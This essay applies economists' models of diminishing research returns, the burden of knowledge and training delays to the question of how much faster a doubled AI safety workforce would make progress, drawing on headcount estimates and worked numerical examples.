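# Diminishing returns to research effort and the size of the AI safety workforce

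## What is being asked, and the basic model of research output

Diminishing returns to research effort means that additional effort tends to yield less than earlier effort did. A field that doubles its number of researchers usually moves faster, but rarely twice as fast. One reason is that the easier discoveries tend to come first. Newcomers to a mature field also have more to learn before they can contribute, people working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and some steps cannot begin until others end.

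AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its technical branch works on the systems themselves, for example by tracing what happens inside a neural network or by testing models for dangerous abilities. The non-technical branch covers policy, governance and advocacy. The field is small and has grown quickly, and its funders must decide how much further to expand it. Their practical question is how much sooner the technical workforce would solve its problems if it doubled in size.

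"Sooner" and "faster" can refer to different quantities. The rate of progress is how much the field learns in a year at its present size. Cumulative progress is everything it has learned so far. The finishing date is when that total reaches the level needed to solve the problem. Doubling the headcount (measured in full-time equivalents) raises the rate at once and the total only gradually. The effect on the finishing date depends on how much work remains and how fast the field would have grown anyway.

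### The idea production function

Growth economists start from an identity. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues write economic growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, where research productivity means progress per researcher per year. The number of researchers has been rising, they observe, while research productivity has been falling. The identity holds by definition, so it cannot explain the fall. An idea production function goes further and ties the rate of progress to the size of the workforce and to the knowledge it already has:

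growth rate of A = θ · N^λ · A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, and its growth rate is the proportional increase per year. N is the number of researchers. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale and accounts for whatever else makes a field more or less productive, such as the quality of its tools or management.

λ (lambda) governs what happens when more people work at the same moment. At λ = 1, doubling N doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.75, doubling N multiplies the rate by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, and at λ = 0 extra people change nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use this function to estimate how far AI could speed up technology, and they call the loss from λ below 1 "stepping on toes". Its most obvious cause is accidental duplication. At their value of 0.75, a hundredfold increase in research effort makes research only about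 30 times faster.

β (beta) governs how progress slows as knowledge accumulates, an effect with the nickname "fishing out". If β is 0, a fixed workforce achieves the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so a fixed workforce adds the same absolute amount every year. Above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks. β also takes in the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that a newcomer must learn, because that burden rises with A too.

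Dividing the formula by N gives research productivity, θ · N^(λ−1) · A^(−β). Productivity falls as the workforce grows if λ is below 1, and as knowledge grows if β is above 0. The workforce and knowledge have historically grown together, so it is hard to separate their effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this difficulty, and assuming a lower λ leads to a lower estimate of β. The distinction matters for workforce planning because a funder can avoid some duplication by spreading the same number of researcher-years (a researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year) over a longer period, but this doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find.

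### A worked example

This example uses λ = 0.75 and, to keep the arithmetic easy, β = 1. The field starts with a knowledge stock of 1,000 points, and θ is set so that 600 researchers add 100 points a year. The field solves its problem when the stock reaches 2,000, which takes 600 researchers ten years. Other headcounts give the following results.

| Headcount | Points per year | Average per researcher | Added by one more researcher | Years to reach 2,000 | Researcher-years used |
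|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 59 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 16.8 | 5,000 |
| 600 | 100 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 10.0 | 6,000 |
| 1,200 | 168 | 0.140 | 0.105 | 5.9 | 7,100 |
| 2,400 | 283 | 0.118 | 0.088 | 3.5 | 8,500 |

The third column is the average return, or progress per person, and the fourth is the marginal return, the extra progress from one more person. In this formula the marginal return is always λ times the average, which here is three quarters of it. Someone who expects the next recruit to add the average amount will therefore overestimate that recruit's contribution by a third.

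The values in both columns fall as the field grows, but never below zero. Returns would be negative only if total output dropped when somebody joined, which might happen if newcomers took up more of their colleagues' time than they gave back. The formula cannot produce that outcome while λ is positive. Diminishing returns therefore don't show that a field has too many people, but they do affect how much the next person is worth compared with the cost of hiring them.

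Going from 600 people to 1,200 immediately raises the rate of progress by 68%. After five years the larger field has added 841 points where the smaller one would have added 500, so its total stock is only 23% higher (1,841 against 1,500). The larger field finishes about four years earlier but uses about 1,100 more researcher-years. If the doubling comes in year five instead, the larger field finishes the remaining 500 points in three years, which saves only two years.

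The fraction of time saved does not depend on β. For a fixed workforce and any β above zero, integrating the formula gives the time T needed to get from a stock A₀ to a stock A₁:

T = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (β · θ · N^λ)

N appears only in the denominator, so permanently doubling it multiplies the time required by 2^(−λ), which is 0.59 at λ = 0.75. The share of time saved depends only on λ, so it is the same whether the ideas are hard enough to take ten years or fifty.

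β comes back in when the aim is to hold a high rate of growth. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, N^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that the workforce must grow at β/λ times the growth rate of knowledge. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to a century of technological progress squeezed into a decade. Reaching ten times the present rate takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much research effort. With β at 2.4, the figure they use for the whole economy, effort must then go on growing by 40% a year to keep the rate there, and by the end of the decade it stands at roughly 620 times its starting level.

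### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, a large enough N can make any job arbitrarily short. Real projects contain serial time, meaning steps that must happen one after another however many people are working. MacAskill and Moorhouse give human drug trials as an example of work that more thinking cannot easily speed up. They also try a version of the function in which progress rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each further doubling adds a smaller proportional gain. A single λ may describe the effect of a doubling fairly well but that of a thousandfold increase badly.

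A new recruit also adds as much to N from the first day as a fully trained researcher. But recruits need months or years of training, which takes up their trainers' time, so a hiring drive raises output only after a delay and may lower it at first. N doesn't measure differences in ability or the supply of other research inputs, such as computing power and laboratory equipment.

The model also simplifies by assuming that A rises smoothly. This suits an economy, where thousands of small improvements add up. In a field with one large unsolved problem, researchers may not know which of several approaches will work, and most of their effort may go into approaches that fail. Adding researchers then gives the field more chances of success, though knowledge may hardly seem to grow in the meantime.

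A is also hard to measure in AI safety. Economists can use total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, as a proxy for A. AI safety has no accepted equivalent, and nobody knows what level of A would be enough. The formula can therefore show how much doubling research effort would shorten the remaining time (by about 40% if λ is 0.75), but not how long the remaining time is.

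### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is the most detailed count of the field. He estimated that, as of September 2025, about 600 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. His earlier count, for 2022, was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

McAleese listed 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published output. He describes each final figure as an intuitive guess. His largest technical estimates are 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute and 40 at the AI company Anthropic. He puts Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15. He took the non-technical total from a second list of 49 organisations.

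The method favours organisations that visibly specialise in safety. It can miss university researchers who do relevant work under another label, and McAleese says that it may miss large numbers of company staff who work on safety part of the time. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the new analysis had raised all the estimates for past years, and inferred that the current total might also be 50% to 100% too low, which would imply 900 to 1,200 technical staff. That inference is weaker than it seems, because McAleese had changed his method between the two counts. He now assigns each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so the new method itself inflates the early years.

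The same assumption distorts the growth rate, because inflated early figures make a fitted curve too flat. McAleese's curve rises by 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. Going from 300 to 600 in three years implies 26% a year, but some of that rise comes from a longer list of organisations. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, separately estimates 400 people, three quarters of them technical. This matches the older count, but the estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from 200 to 1,000, so the match is not strong confirmation.

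Figures from 2026 vary mainly because they cover different groups. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, looked at staffing at the AI companies and judged that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, refers to a much broader group, everyone focused on the most important challenges from AI, and puts it at only a few thousand.

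*PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026) uses a narrow definition, counting only direct attempts to work out how to make AI that is far more capable than people act as intended. It lists two organisations, parts of Google DeepMind and some individuals elsewhere. A commenter objected that research on supervising and understanding current models should also count, and put direct alignment work at a few hundred people. None of these figures is an update of McAleese's list. If his total grew by 21% to 26% a year, it would reach roughly 730 to 760 technical staff by autumn 2026. All of these figures count only people, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse include the work of AI systems in research effort, so a human headcount increasingly understates N.

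The estimated effect of adding a given number of people depends on which headcount is used for the existing field, because the formula uses proportional growth. Adding 600 people to a field of 600 doubles its size and, at λ = 0.75, raises the rate of progress by 68%. If the field already has 1,200 people, adding 600 raises the rate by 36%.

Doubling a field saves less time if the field would have grown anyway. Suppose headcount was going to rise by 21% a year, and the field would solve some problem in ten years. With twice as many people at every moment and λ = 0.75, it would solve the problem in about 7.4 years, saving 2.6 years. The same doubling would save four years in a field of constant size that would also have taken ten. For a field growing at 21% a year, doubling can't save more than about 3.6 years on any problem, because the field would have doubled by itself in that time.

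## Ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates

How much work a field still has to do depends heavily on β, the exponent for how progress slows as knowledge accumulates. Most of the evidence on β comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) compared research effort with its results across the US economy and in several industries. Most later work on the question starts from this study, including work that disputes it.

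### Measuring effort and results

Many standard growth models assume a β of zero. The study tests that assumption by checking whether research productivity has stayed level over time.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending rather than headcount. They divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with a college degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. This puts equipment and salaries into one unit. It also partly adjusts for talent, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total. In their main results they set λ to 1, so any loss from overlapping work shows up as a larger β.

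"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity for the whole economy by dividing growth in total factor productivity by research effort. Effort is investment in "intellectual property products", which are mainly R&D but also include software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, effort rose 23-fold while growth in total factor productivity drifted downwards, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Nearly all of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

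National totals can mislead, however. If the economy kept adding new kinds of product while the number of researchers per product stayed constant, total research effort would rise and growth would stay the same, even though no product had become harder to improve. Several economists proposed this explanation in the late 1990s, which is why Bloom and colleagues went on to study individual technologies.

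### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

A well-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate of 35% a year held from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining it took an 18-fold increase in research effort across 41 chip firms and equipment makers.

The factor depends on whose research is counted. It drops to 8 if each firm's R&D counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and rises to 26 on a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347, mostly because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's R&D in 1971. Leaving out early participants can thus be enough to make measured productivity fall steeply. Estimating productivity in AI safety from a list of today's organisations would carry the same risk.

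Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have roughly doubled since 1960, growing at about 1.5% a year. Research on better seeds rose much faster, by a factor of 23 for corn. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection makes the rise in effort smaller, and for cotton it turns a fall in research productivity into a rise.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical results by new drugs and years of life saved, rather than by percentage growth. The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year has shown little trend since 1970, while the industry's research effort has risen ninefold. For cancer and heart disease, the paper counts the years of life saved through falling death rates. It measures effort by the number of publications on the disease, or only those reporting clinical trials. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of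 life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Publications are a rough measure of effort, since researchers can spread the same work over more papers.

The cancer figures also include an exception that matters for young fields. Research productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s, for all cancers together and for breast cancer. Bloom and colleagues conclude that in some areas new ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

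The final set of evidence covers publicly traded US companies, with research output measured by growth in sales, market value or employment. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because a company's sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. Results also varied widely between firms, and research productivity rose at 22% of those observed over two decades.

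| Case | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
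| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold | – |
| Heart disease trials, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold | – |
| Firms' sales, three decades | 3.8-fold | fell 9-fold | 1.1 |

### What a given β implies

Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology improves. For the US economy these rates are about 5.1% and 1.5% a year, so β is 3.4. If λ is 1, keeping growth constant requires 2^β times as many researchers for each doubling of technology, or 10.6 times as many in this case. The result is sensitive to the inputs. If technology had improved by 1.65% a year instead of 1.5%, β would be 3.1 and each doubling would need 8.6 times as many researchers. At 1.5% a year, technology doubles about every 46 years, so with a β of 3.4 the research workforce must double every 13 or 14 years to keep growth steady.

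For chips the same division gives 7/35, or 0.2. Each doubling of transistor numbers needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before, and demand for better chips was strong enough to fund the increase. Research productivity still fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, because the chip industry went through 21 doublings while technology in the wider economy went through slightly less than one. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore weak evidence of a high β, since the field may just have advanced very fast.

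### Is exponential growth the right benchmark?

DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper by Bloom and colleagues, accepted that ideas were getting harder to find under their formula, but asked why that formula should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues largely grant that their finding depends on how an idea is defined. They define it as a proportional improvement, call this "just a convenient definition", and suggest that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

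Measured by absolute gains, research productivity rose for chips but fell for corn, the US economy and new drugs, so DeLong's objection reverses the headline result only for chips. Transistor numbers grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors each researcher added per year rose by a factor of about 160,000. Corn yields only doubled, and the bushels per acre that each seed researcher added fell about 25-fold. In the US economy, technology roughly tripled, and the absolute gain per researcher fell about 14-fold. New drugs were already measured as a plain count, and that count per unit of effort fell too.

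β also changes with the scale used to measure knowledge. If someone measured chips by the tenth root of their transistor count, β would come out at 2 instead of 0.2, although nothing about the research would have changed. A tenth root is an odd choice, but the usefulness of a chip may well grow far more slowly than its transistor count. The gap between 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy is thus partly a difference in units. For AI safety, which has no agreed unit at all, a borrowed β means little until somebody says what it is measuring.

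Alston and Pardey (2022) object to the same formula in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, drawing mainly on US agriculture. They accept that research effort has grown much faster than farm productivity, but deny that this shows research productivity is falling or ideas are getting scarcer.

### Other explanations for the decline

Even with the benchmark settled, growth per researcher could fall for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate how many ideas a given amount of R&D produces from how much growth follows from those ideas. They use patents as a proxy for ideas and match them to census records of all private US employers from 1977 to 2021.

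Fort and colleagues find no decline in the first step, from R&D to patents. Patents per dollar of R&D rose, and so did the number of breakthrough patents, meaning those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D by 10% later obtained about 2.6% more patents. By the mid-2010s the figure was 4.8%. The second step, from a firm's patents to its growth in sales per worker, held steady. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined. Fort and colleagues also object that the Bloom model can fit any data, since its users can choose a different β for each industry and period.

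Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 essay based partly on an earlier version of this research, attributes slower productivity growth to markets. It cites evidence that more productive firms no longer take as much market share from less productive ones as they once did. In the essay's farming example, if researchers kept breeding better seeds but farmers stopped buying them, yields would stagnate, and an economist who looked only at yields would conclude that the researchers had run out of ideas. Something similar could happen in AI safety if researchers found useful methods but AI companies did not adopt them.

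Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. They cover only some discoveries, and the ones they miss could be more important and harder to find. The mix of patents has also changed. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services reached 66% by the 2010s. The rise in breakthroughs per dollar may therefore be due in large part to research moving into newer fields, and ideas could still be getting scarcer in the older ones.

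*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) points to a decline in researchers' average ability as a cause of diminishing returns. The share of the US workforce employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, and if the most able people went into research first, later recruits would have lowered the average. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average. In their model, the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because far more people went to college.

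Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by the average graduate wage, which ought to remove some of this effect. But as they point out, if graduates as a group have become less able, that wage understates what a graduate of constant ability would now earn, so the division overstates the growth in effort. They got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of the graduate wage.

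Ekerdt and Wu calculate a long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high when they allow for falling researcher ability. In models of this kind, long-run growth is inversely proportional to β, so the same correction would reduce a β of 3.4 to about 1.8. That is still well above the value for chips, and high enough for absolute gains per researcher to shrink.

The possible causes of falling research productivity have different remedies. The dilution of talent should stop once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce, and a funder can limit it by hiring selectively. Poor adoption of results calls for spending to get them used. Longer training, another possible cause, calls for changes in how people enter a field. If ideas are running out, the only ways forward are more effort, better tools or a move to a different problem. Bloom and colleagues attribute nearly all of the fall to this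 last cause. Later studies give good reason to think that its true share is smaller, but none yet shows by how much.

### Returns in AI software

The closest field to AI safety with usable measurements is research that makes AI software more efficient. Its output is easy to define as the reduction in computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of roughly three each year.

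Researchers in this area usually report the returns to research effort as r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the idea production function, r is λ/β. If λ is 1, r is about 0.3 for the US economy and 5 for chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At an r of 1.4, doubling cumulative research input makes software about 2.6 times as efficient. With λ at 1, the estimates imply a β between roughly 0.5 and 0.8, so ideas in AI software have become harder to find, but much more slowly than in the economy at large.

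The choice of units is less arbitrary here than for chips. Once AI systems do the research themselves, doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them, so better software enlarges the research workforce. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that progress then accelerates on its own if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed within the estimated range and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

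Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust historical estimates of r before applying them to automated research. Software research requires both thinking and computing power for experiments, and in their scenario only the thinking grows. They therefore give thinking an exponent α below 1, which reduces r from λ/β to λα/β. If α were 0.6, for example, a historical r of 1.9 would fall to 1.1. They then raise r because AI researchers would become more capable as well as more numerous. Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

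In their model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(λα(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If λα is 0.5, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last at their median r, and 68% more at the bottom of their range. They also assume that software efficiency has a ceiling, between a million and ten quadrillion times that of the first system able to fully automate AI research. They lower r steadily to zero as software approaches this ceiling. With a constant β, each doubling takes more research effort than the last, but there is no ceiling.

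Davidson and Houlden say that their results depend significantly on guesswork and subjective judgement. The historical data also have problems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. It also says that most of the progress may have come from better training data, and that much of the measured gain may reflect a few changes that help more as models get larger. If so, efficiency rose partly because companies were building larger models, and the historical r overstates how easily researchers find new ideas.

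### What carries over to AI safety

Economists ask how many researchers it takes to keep growth steady, whereas AI safety researchers mostly want to solve certain problems. For that purpose, β determines how much more effort each doubling of knowledge takes than the one before. When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^β times as many researcher-years as the previous one.

The time AI safety researchers would need to double what the field knows depends heavily on β. McAleese's growth curve, which reaches 600 technical staff in 2025, implies a total of about 3,000 researcher-years since 2010. If the field knew next to nothing in 2010, doubling its current knowledge would take about 1,900 more researcher-years with a β of 0.7, which is within the range for AI software, 3,000 with a β of 1, and almost 23,000 with a β of 3.1. A constant staff of 600 would need about three, five or 38 years, respectively.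 Doubling the staff would halve these times, saving about a year and a half at the lowest β and 19 years at the highest, and a funder would view those savings very differently.

The growth economists' version of the question still partly applies, because the problems change as AI systems do. Chan and colleagues note that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. If safety knowledge has to keep up with AI capabilities, the field must sustain a growth rate, and its research effort must grow β times as fast as the knowledge it needs. A one-off doubling of the workforce would then let the field keep up for a while before it started to fall behind again.

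Nobody has measured β for AI safety, so whether it is low or high is open to argument. One reason to expect plenty of easy results is that people have done so little work. Chan and colleagues mention that the leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so the entire technical safety effort since 2010 may amount to about a year's work by their present staff. The cancer figures show a decade of rising productivity, so returns can increase early on, perhaps because researchers are still building the tools that later work relies on. Each new generation of models also behaves in ways that nobody has studied, which adds more accessible questions. New subjects did not prevent research productivity from declining across the US economy as a whole, but AI systems are changing much faster than most technologies.

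Some parts of the field, such as the direct work on aligning superhuman AI that Nguyen and Barnett counted, have fewer researchers than others. The first results in such a neglected area might take little effort. But the area may also have few researchers because capable people looked at it and could not find a way to begin, in which case its small headcount is a sign of difficulty.

Researchers tend to choose questions on which they can make visible progress, often those with a clear measure of success. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already produced better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, but they describe the reliable use of AI systems to oversee other AI systems as unsolved. If this pattern is general, the problems still open are harder than the average solved one. AI safety may also have fewer easy problems left than its youth suggests.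 It draws on decades of work in machine learning, statistics and computer security, and researchers in those fields may have found many of the easier results before anyone called the work safety research.

Both arguments could be right, because a field can have many easy results and still make slow progress on its most important questions. The number of cancer trials published each year rose 14-fold between 1975 and 2006, but the benefit from falling cancer mortality peaked around 1990, at more than 100 years of life saved per 1,000 people, and fell to about 60 in the 2000s. The trial count alone would have suggested rapid progress. AI safety has plenty of papers to count but no equivalent of years of life saved, so a funder who judges the field by its output could easily mistake a high β for a low one.

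## The burden of knowledge: longer training and narrower specialists

The exponent β reflects the burden of knowledge as well as the scarcity of ideas. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from the Jones who wrote with Bloom, studied this burden in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009).

### Jones's argument and data

Jones starts from the fact that innovators "are not born at the frontier of knowledge", in the words of *As Science Evolves*. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers can train for longer or master a narrower area. Longer training leaves fewer working years. Narrower expertise limits the problems a person can solve alone, so people form teams. A problem that once needed one broadly educated inventor may now need three specialists, which lowers output per person even if the problem is no harder. Jones offers this as a reason productivity growth did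 not speed up during the twentieth century, although far more people were doing research.

Jones tested the argument on US patent records. Per decade, inventors' age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years, the chance that an inventor switched technical fields between patents fell by about 6%, and the average team grew by about 17%.

More surprisingly, inventors in fields with a deeper body of knowledge were hardly any older at first invention than those in other fields, though they were more specialised and worked in larger teams. Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their field. If a deep field required extra years of training for the same reward, people would go elsewhere, so its entrants specialise more narrowly instead.

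In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk for the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones described newer evidence on specialisation from Hill and colleagues, who measured how far each paper or patent departed from its authors' earlier work. The further it departed, the less likely it was to have a large impact, and this "pivot penalty" was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

Each of these trends has other possible explanations. People may start inventing later because employers demand more qualifications than the work needs, or because richer societies can afford longer education. Teams may have grown because communication became cheaper, equipment became more expensive or researchers began sharing credit more generously. Larger fields can also support narrower specialists. The pivot penalty may partly reflect reputation, since newcomers to a field have fewer colleagues who will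 notice and cite their work. The burden of knowledge would explain all the trends at once, but the data cannot show how much of each it caused.

The essay *against the burden of knowledge* disputes the premise that knowledge only accumulates. When astronomers put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, their successors no longer needed the elaborate geometry of the old Earth-centred model. A better theory can reduce what researchers must learn before they can contribute something new. This is a good objection to the idea that the burden must always grow, but it doesn't show that such replacements happen often enough to offset everything else newcomers have to learn. The steepening pivot penalty suggests that they don't.

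The size of these trends also suggests that the burden of knowledge contributes to the decline in research productivity but is not the main cause. If first inventions came 0.6 years later each decade for 70 years, inventors would lose about four years, or a tenth of a 40-year career. If teams grew by 17% per decade over those 70 years and each team produced no more than before, output per person would fall by a factor of three. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity for the US economy fell by a factor of 41 over roughly that time. This calculation ignores the possibility that narrow expertise may also make each team's ideas less valuable.

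### A cost that comes before any output

The burden of knowledge lengthens the training each researcher needs before producing anything, while scarcer ideas slow down everyone in a field, including people with decades of experience. If a research career, including training, runs from age 22 to 62, extending training from five years to eight cuts the productive years from 35 to 32. That reduces lifetime output by about 9%, even if every idea is as easy to find as before.

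Because every entrant needs this training, the amount of training the field requires depends on how long people stay. Ten people who each work for two years after training provide the same 20 productive years as two people who each work for ten, but they need five times as much training. Some trainees also never join the field. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from April 2026, the training programme MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. At that rate, 1.25 people must be trained for each one who joins the field.

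### A worked example of delay

In the first section's worked example, 600 researchers add 100 points of knowledge a year, with λ at 0.75, and need ten years to add 1,000 points. Suppose, using illustrative values, that the field now hires 600 more people at once and that they take three years to reach full productivity. Each recruit contributes nothing in the first year, a third of a trained researcher's work in the second and two thirds in the third. Each also takes up 20% of a trained researcher's time in the first year and 10% in the second.

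| Year | Headcount | Equivalent in trained researchers | Points added that year | Total points added | Total without hiring | Total if recruits needed no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 480 | 85 | 85 | 100 | 168 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 740 | 117 | 202 | 200 | 336 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 147 | 348 | 300 | 505 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 168 | 516 | 400 | 673 |

In the first year, the field has twice as many people but produces 15% less. It recovers the lost output only at the end of the second year. After three years, it has gained 48 points from the expansion, less than a quarter of the 205 it would have gained if the recruits had arrived fully trained.

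The training delay matters much less for problems that take a long time to solve. The larger field adds its 1,000 points in 6.9 years, compared with 5.9 if nobody needed training and ten without the recruits. For a problem that the original 600 could solve in three years, the expansion saves about four months, compared with fifteen if nobody needed training. For one they could solve in two years, it saves almost nothing. Anyone who expects AI systems to become dangerous within two years should therefore put little weight on the direct output of people who are only now starting to train, unless those people learn much faster than in this example.

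### Fast growth and average experience

A growing field contains many recent arrivals. If headcount grows at a continuous rate g and people leave at a rate d, their average experience in the field settles at 1/(g + d). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* shows technical staff doubling between 2022 and 2025, which implies a g of 0.23 per year. If nobody left, average experience would be 4.3 years, and half of the staff would have less than three. If a tenth of the staff left every year, the average would drop to three years. With the same departure rate but no growth, it would be nine and a half years.

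Under the worked example's training assumptions, and if no one leaves, a field growing by 26% a year has the research capacity of a fully trained workforce 58% as large. That is, in effect, the headcount it had about two years and four months earlier. Faster growth lowers the percentage, to 38% if headcount grows by 50% a year and 17% if it doubles each year. Total capacity still rises in all these cases, but headcount overstates it more when growth is faster.

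Rapid growth also leaves fewer experienced people to train each newcomer. MATS Research, which runs the training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that a shortage of senior researchers was holding the field back even where money was available, because each one can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers. Organisations therefore hire mainly people who need little supervision, which makes it harder for others to gain experience.

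*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If the technical field grew at 26% a year and nobody left, about 380 people would have at least three years' experience in 2026, or one for every five to seven fellows. The true ratio may be better, because many fellowships are short and some mentors work outside the organisations in that count. Even so, it is hard to see how the field could employ most of these fellows and supervise them closely.

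### How long safety researchers take to train

AI safety has a short literature, and newcomers can skip some of it. Mechanistic interpretability, one of the larger technical areas, studies how neural networks work internally. Neel Nanda leads a team working on it at Google DeepMind. In *how to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), he advises people who already know Python and introductory machine learning to spend at most a month on the basics. He then suggests two to four weeks of small projects, each lasting one to five days, before a gradual move to more ambitious work. Complete newcomers to the area whom Nanda supervises at MATS can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months.

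Nanda also warns that the area has fads, which attract many researchers for a year or so and then fade as their limitations become clear. One recent fad was making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. This fits the objection that old knowledge often becomes unnecessary. It also means some of what experienced researchers know loses its value, so they have to keep learning.

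Publishing a paper under supervision is different from leading a project. Nanda says that "research taste", the judgement needed to choose promising problems, develops slowly because researchers may wait a long time to find out whether a choice was good. The organisations MATS Research interviewed called it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. They also said a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell whether someone can work well without close supervision.

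Nanda's own career shows how quickly someone can reach a leadership role. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him, he was 26, had no PhD, and had mentored around 50 people in about four years of working in the area. He credits luck and timing, since someone who enters a fast-growing field early can soon become one of its most experienced members. His case is therefore a poor guide to how long the average recruit needs, and a short path to leadership may reflect a lack of senior people as much as a light burden of knowledge.

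Nobody appears to have measured how long safety researchers take, on average, to lead a project. The natural sciences provide a rough comparison. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) follows 2.3 million careers and estimates that a junior scientist who does not use AI methods takes 8.7 years on average to lead a first project. Safety researchers probably take less time, but the three years in the worked example could be too short for people who will set research directions and too long for those who carry out well-defined experiments.

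The length of training also depends on what recruits already know. Safety jobs that involve changing the models AI companies sell require senior software engineering skills, which people usually build up over years in industry. Hiring experienced engineers for these jobs avoids much of the delay in the worked example, but only as long as other employers keep training them.

### Whether AI tools shorten the learning

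Nanda believes that AI tools make it much easier to enter a field, and attributes much of a recent improvement in his MATS trainees to better language models. But people can do better work with a tool even if they haven't learned more. Researchers can check whether they have by testing them after taking the tool away.

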